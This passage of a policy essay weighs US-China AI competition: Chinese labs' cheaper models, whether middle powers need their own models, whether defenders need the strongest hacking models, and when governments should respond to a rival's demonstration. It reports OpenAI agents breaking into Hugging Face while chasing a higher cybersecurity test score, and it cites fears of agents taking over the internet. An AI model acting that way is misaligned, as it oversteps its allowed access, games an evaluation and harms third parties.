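Someone in Beijing could reverse the American argument and say that the United States has the best models and could use them to break into Chinese networks, so China needs models just as good. Some Chinese labs do aim for the frontier. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company was still pursuing AGI, and Rhodium Group reports that DeepSeek and others share that aim. Anthropic reports that Chinese executives have told interviewers and investors they worry about falling further behind because they lack chips, and that one called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

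The case for cheaper models is that most work does not require the best one. Rhodium Group describes a strategy of putting cheap open-weight models in factories, devices and government offices, then selling the same systems abroad. Even American companies are using cheap open-weight models for routine tasks and saving expensive models for the hardest jobs.

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) adds that China may never need one company to beat the best American labs at everything. Different companies can lead in different things, as ByteDance has done with AI video. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June after training it entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of that month, LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay for access to many models.

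But Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that Chinese companies have had to concentrate on efficiency because they have fewer chips and much less money than their American competitors. Their choice to build cheaper models is therefore evidence that frontier models are hard for China to obtain, but not that cheaper ones are an adequate substitute.

A country that wants hundreds of millions of people to use AI also needs a lot of chips for inference, even if its models are cheap. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If that is right, a shortage of chips could hold back China's adoption strategy as well as its frontier labs.

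For economic growth, a country "has" a capability when it is widely adopted, which depends more on price and chips than on how the country's models rank. For espionage and defence against it, having the capability means having a few dependable copies. China could therefore need frontier models for one purpose but not the other.

Relying on cheaper models would start to look like a bad strategy if important jobs appeared that only frontier models could do, and cheap models took years to catch up on those jobs. It would look equally bad if tests showed that the newest American models could regularly break into networks that defenders had secured with models a few months older. If neither happened, China could save a great deal of money by letting American labs go first.

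### Do middle powers need models of their own?

Countries such as Canada, France and Japan are rich and technically advanced, but none has a lab that competes with the best American and Chinese ones. Foreign policy writers often call these countries middle powers. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind.

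In June 2026, an American order barring foreigners from accessing Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to shut the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. According to Rhodium Group, this strengthened the perception that closed models threaten national independence if access can be denied. A Canadian hospital that had built its record-keeping around Fable 5 would have had no say in the decision and no time to prepare. On this view, middle powers need their own models because no others are dependable enough for essential work.

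The reply is that a frontier model is a very expensive way to protect against a few weeks' interruption, and it might not work, because a country that trains its own model still needs chips, which the United States could also restrict. Rhodium Group expects middle powers to struggle to become self-sufficient in AI, and recommends that American allies pool their demand and production.

A middle option is for a government to download an open-weight model, since nobody can take away the copy. The Canadian hospital could use the best American model on ordinary days and switch to the downloaded one if it lost access. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, which worries some governments, and Anthropic observes that Chinese labs seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed. If they stopped publishing new open-weight models, the downloaded copy would still work but would fall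 further behind every month.

Middle powers also have something to bargain with. American AI chips depend on manufacturers and specialised suppliers in Asia and Europe, some of which have no competitors. The countries where these companies are based might be able to guarantee supplies in exchange for guaranteed access, if they were willing to threaten to interrupt those supplies.

The decision depends on whether a model is deployable, and especially whether its use will still be permitted in a crisis. A leading benchmark score doesn't help a hospital that can't use the model when it needs to. A government could list its essential services and measure how much worse each would run on the fallback model. If hospitals and power companies could manage for several months, assured access plus a downloaded model would be enough. If important services failed, or if the United States cut off an ally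 for years in a political dispute, the case for building a national or shared European model would be much stronger.

### Do defenders need the strongest hacking models?

The argument that a country or lab needs a capability it lacks starts with the example of Firefox. If a model can find flaws that older tools and human experts have missed, the people who maintain important software want to find those flaws first. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview before an American lab did, the Chinese government would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure.

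A small difference between models could matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defender's older model finds 80, and the defender repairs them all. The attacker's newer model can find 90 of the original 100. If those include the same 80, the attacker has 10 left to use. If each model finds flaws at random, the attacker can expect to find 18 of the remaining 20, and in either case one flaw may be enough to get in. With the newer model, the defender would leave the attacker no flaws to use if the model always found the same 90, or about 9 if each search were random.

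The opposing argument is that most defenders need the repairs, not the model. Firefox's makers did not own Mythos Preview, and the browser's millions of users only had to install the update. A hospital would probably be safer with someone to install updates promptly than with its own copy of the best hacking model. Giving the model to every defender would also make it much easier for attackers to get. Rhodium Group thinks fear of uncontrolled hacking is pushing both Washington and Beijing towards restricting access to such models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists how tightly to control access as one of three difficult questions facing American officials.

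Defenders might sometimes manage with a weaker model than the attacker's, even during an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The AI Daily Brief collected a post on X claiming that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had "saved" the site from OpenAI's strongest model. If confirmed, this would be a counterexample to the claim that defenders need models as strong as their attackers', but a single post is very weak evidence.

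Here "having" the model means dependable access to a few copies before attackers get them. Ownership and wide adoption matter little. An experiment could help settle the dispute. Testers would let the best public model search a set of important programs until it stopped finding flaws. After engineers repaired everything it found, the strongest restricted model would search the same programs. If it found hardly any serious flaws, defenders could rely on the public model. If it found many, software makers would need access to the restricted model, although hospitals and banks might still need only the repairs.

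### Waiting for proof and acting on a demonstration

The most serious objection to all of this analysis is that it takes time. Intelligence agencies had years to work out how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed, but AI is developing much faster. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable of taking over the internet. A government that waited for proof of deployment might not get it until the attack happened.

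How much a government loses by waiting depends on three lengths of time. Let D be the time the rival takes to go from a demonstration to deployment, L the time the government takes to notice the deployment, and R the time it takes to respond. If the government starts responding at the demonstration, it is exposed for R − D, or not at all if it finishes before the rival deploys. If it waits until it notices the deployment, it is exposed for L + R. The figures below are invented and are in months.

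| | D | L | R | Exposed if we act at the demonstration | Exposed if we wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow weapon, such as a missile | 36 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Fast AI capability | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Fast AI capability, with a response ready | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Against the slow weapon, acting at the demonstration prevents 18 months of exposure, but the government could study the evidence for two years first and still finish in time. Against the fast AI capability, acting at the demonstration prevents only two months of exposure, because a six-month response would finish too late either way. Shortening the response would prevent much more. So if rivals really can field a new AI capability in weeks, that mainly supports preparing before anyone demonstrates it, for instance by making software easier to update. It gives weaker support for starting a crash programme after each impressive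 test.

Crash programmes can also escalate the race, a risk that the table leaves out. If the United States responds to a Chinese demonstration by building a stronger model, that gives China a reason to respond in turn, and each government may sincerely believe that it is only catching up. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic, which wants a large American lead, expects that a close race would push labs to release models without prudent safety measures.

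Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both slowed down. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the side that is choosing.

| | The other side slows down | The other side races |
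|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 3 | 0 |
| We race | 4 | 1 |

Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous for the racer too, because it might lose control of its AI, so that the 4 becomes a 2. Each side then does best by matching the other, slowing down if the other slows down and racing if it races. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and each side most needs good evidence about what the other is doing. Inspectors might help it more than a better model would. Amodei's plan starts with such inspectors, outside evaluators who would work inside each lab and check that it keeps its safety commitments.

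The Center for American Progress reports that Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right about China, racing is the better choice in both versions of the game. But China may be making the same prediction about the United States, and each country's refusal to pause then confirms the other's prediction. The Center for American Progress wanted the American government to test the prediction in talks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin goes further and calls the belief that China would not slow down one of the biggest misunderstandings about AI in the two countries.

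Amodei would accept democracies slowing down without an agreement, but only by as much as they lead. A lead of eight months, as CAISI estimated in May, would allow much more safety work than the three months by which open-weight models trailed in December. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but both estimated leads are shorter than that. To get that much time, the United States would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China.

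Governments could also decide in advance what evidence would change their policy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes this for automated AI research. Experts would specify which research activities are likely to create severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from that activity. The same approach could work for a rival's capabilities. After a single successful test, a government might take cheap steps, such as repairing software and checking whether the result can be repeated. It would not start a costly programme to build a matching capability until it had evidence that the rival can use its own dependably and at the scale the feared attack requires.
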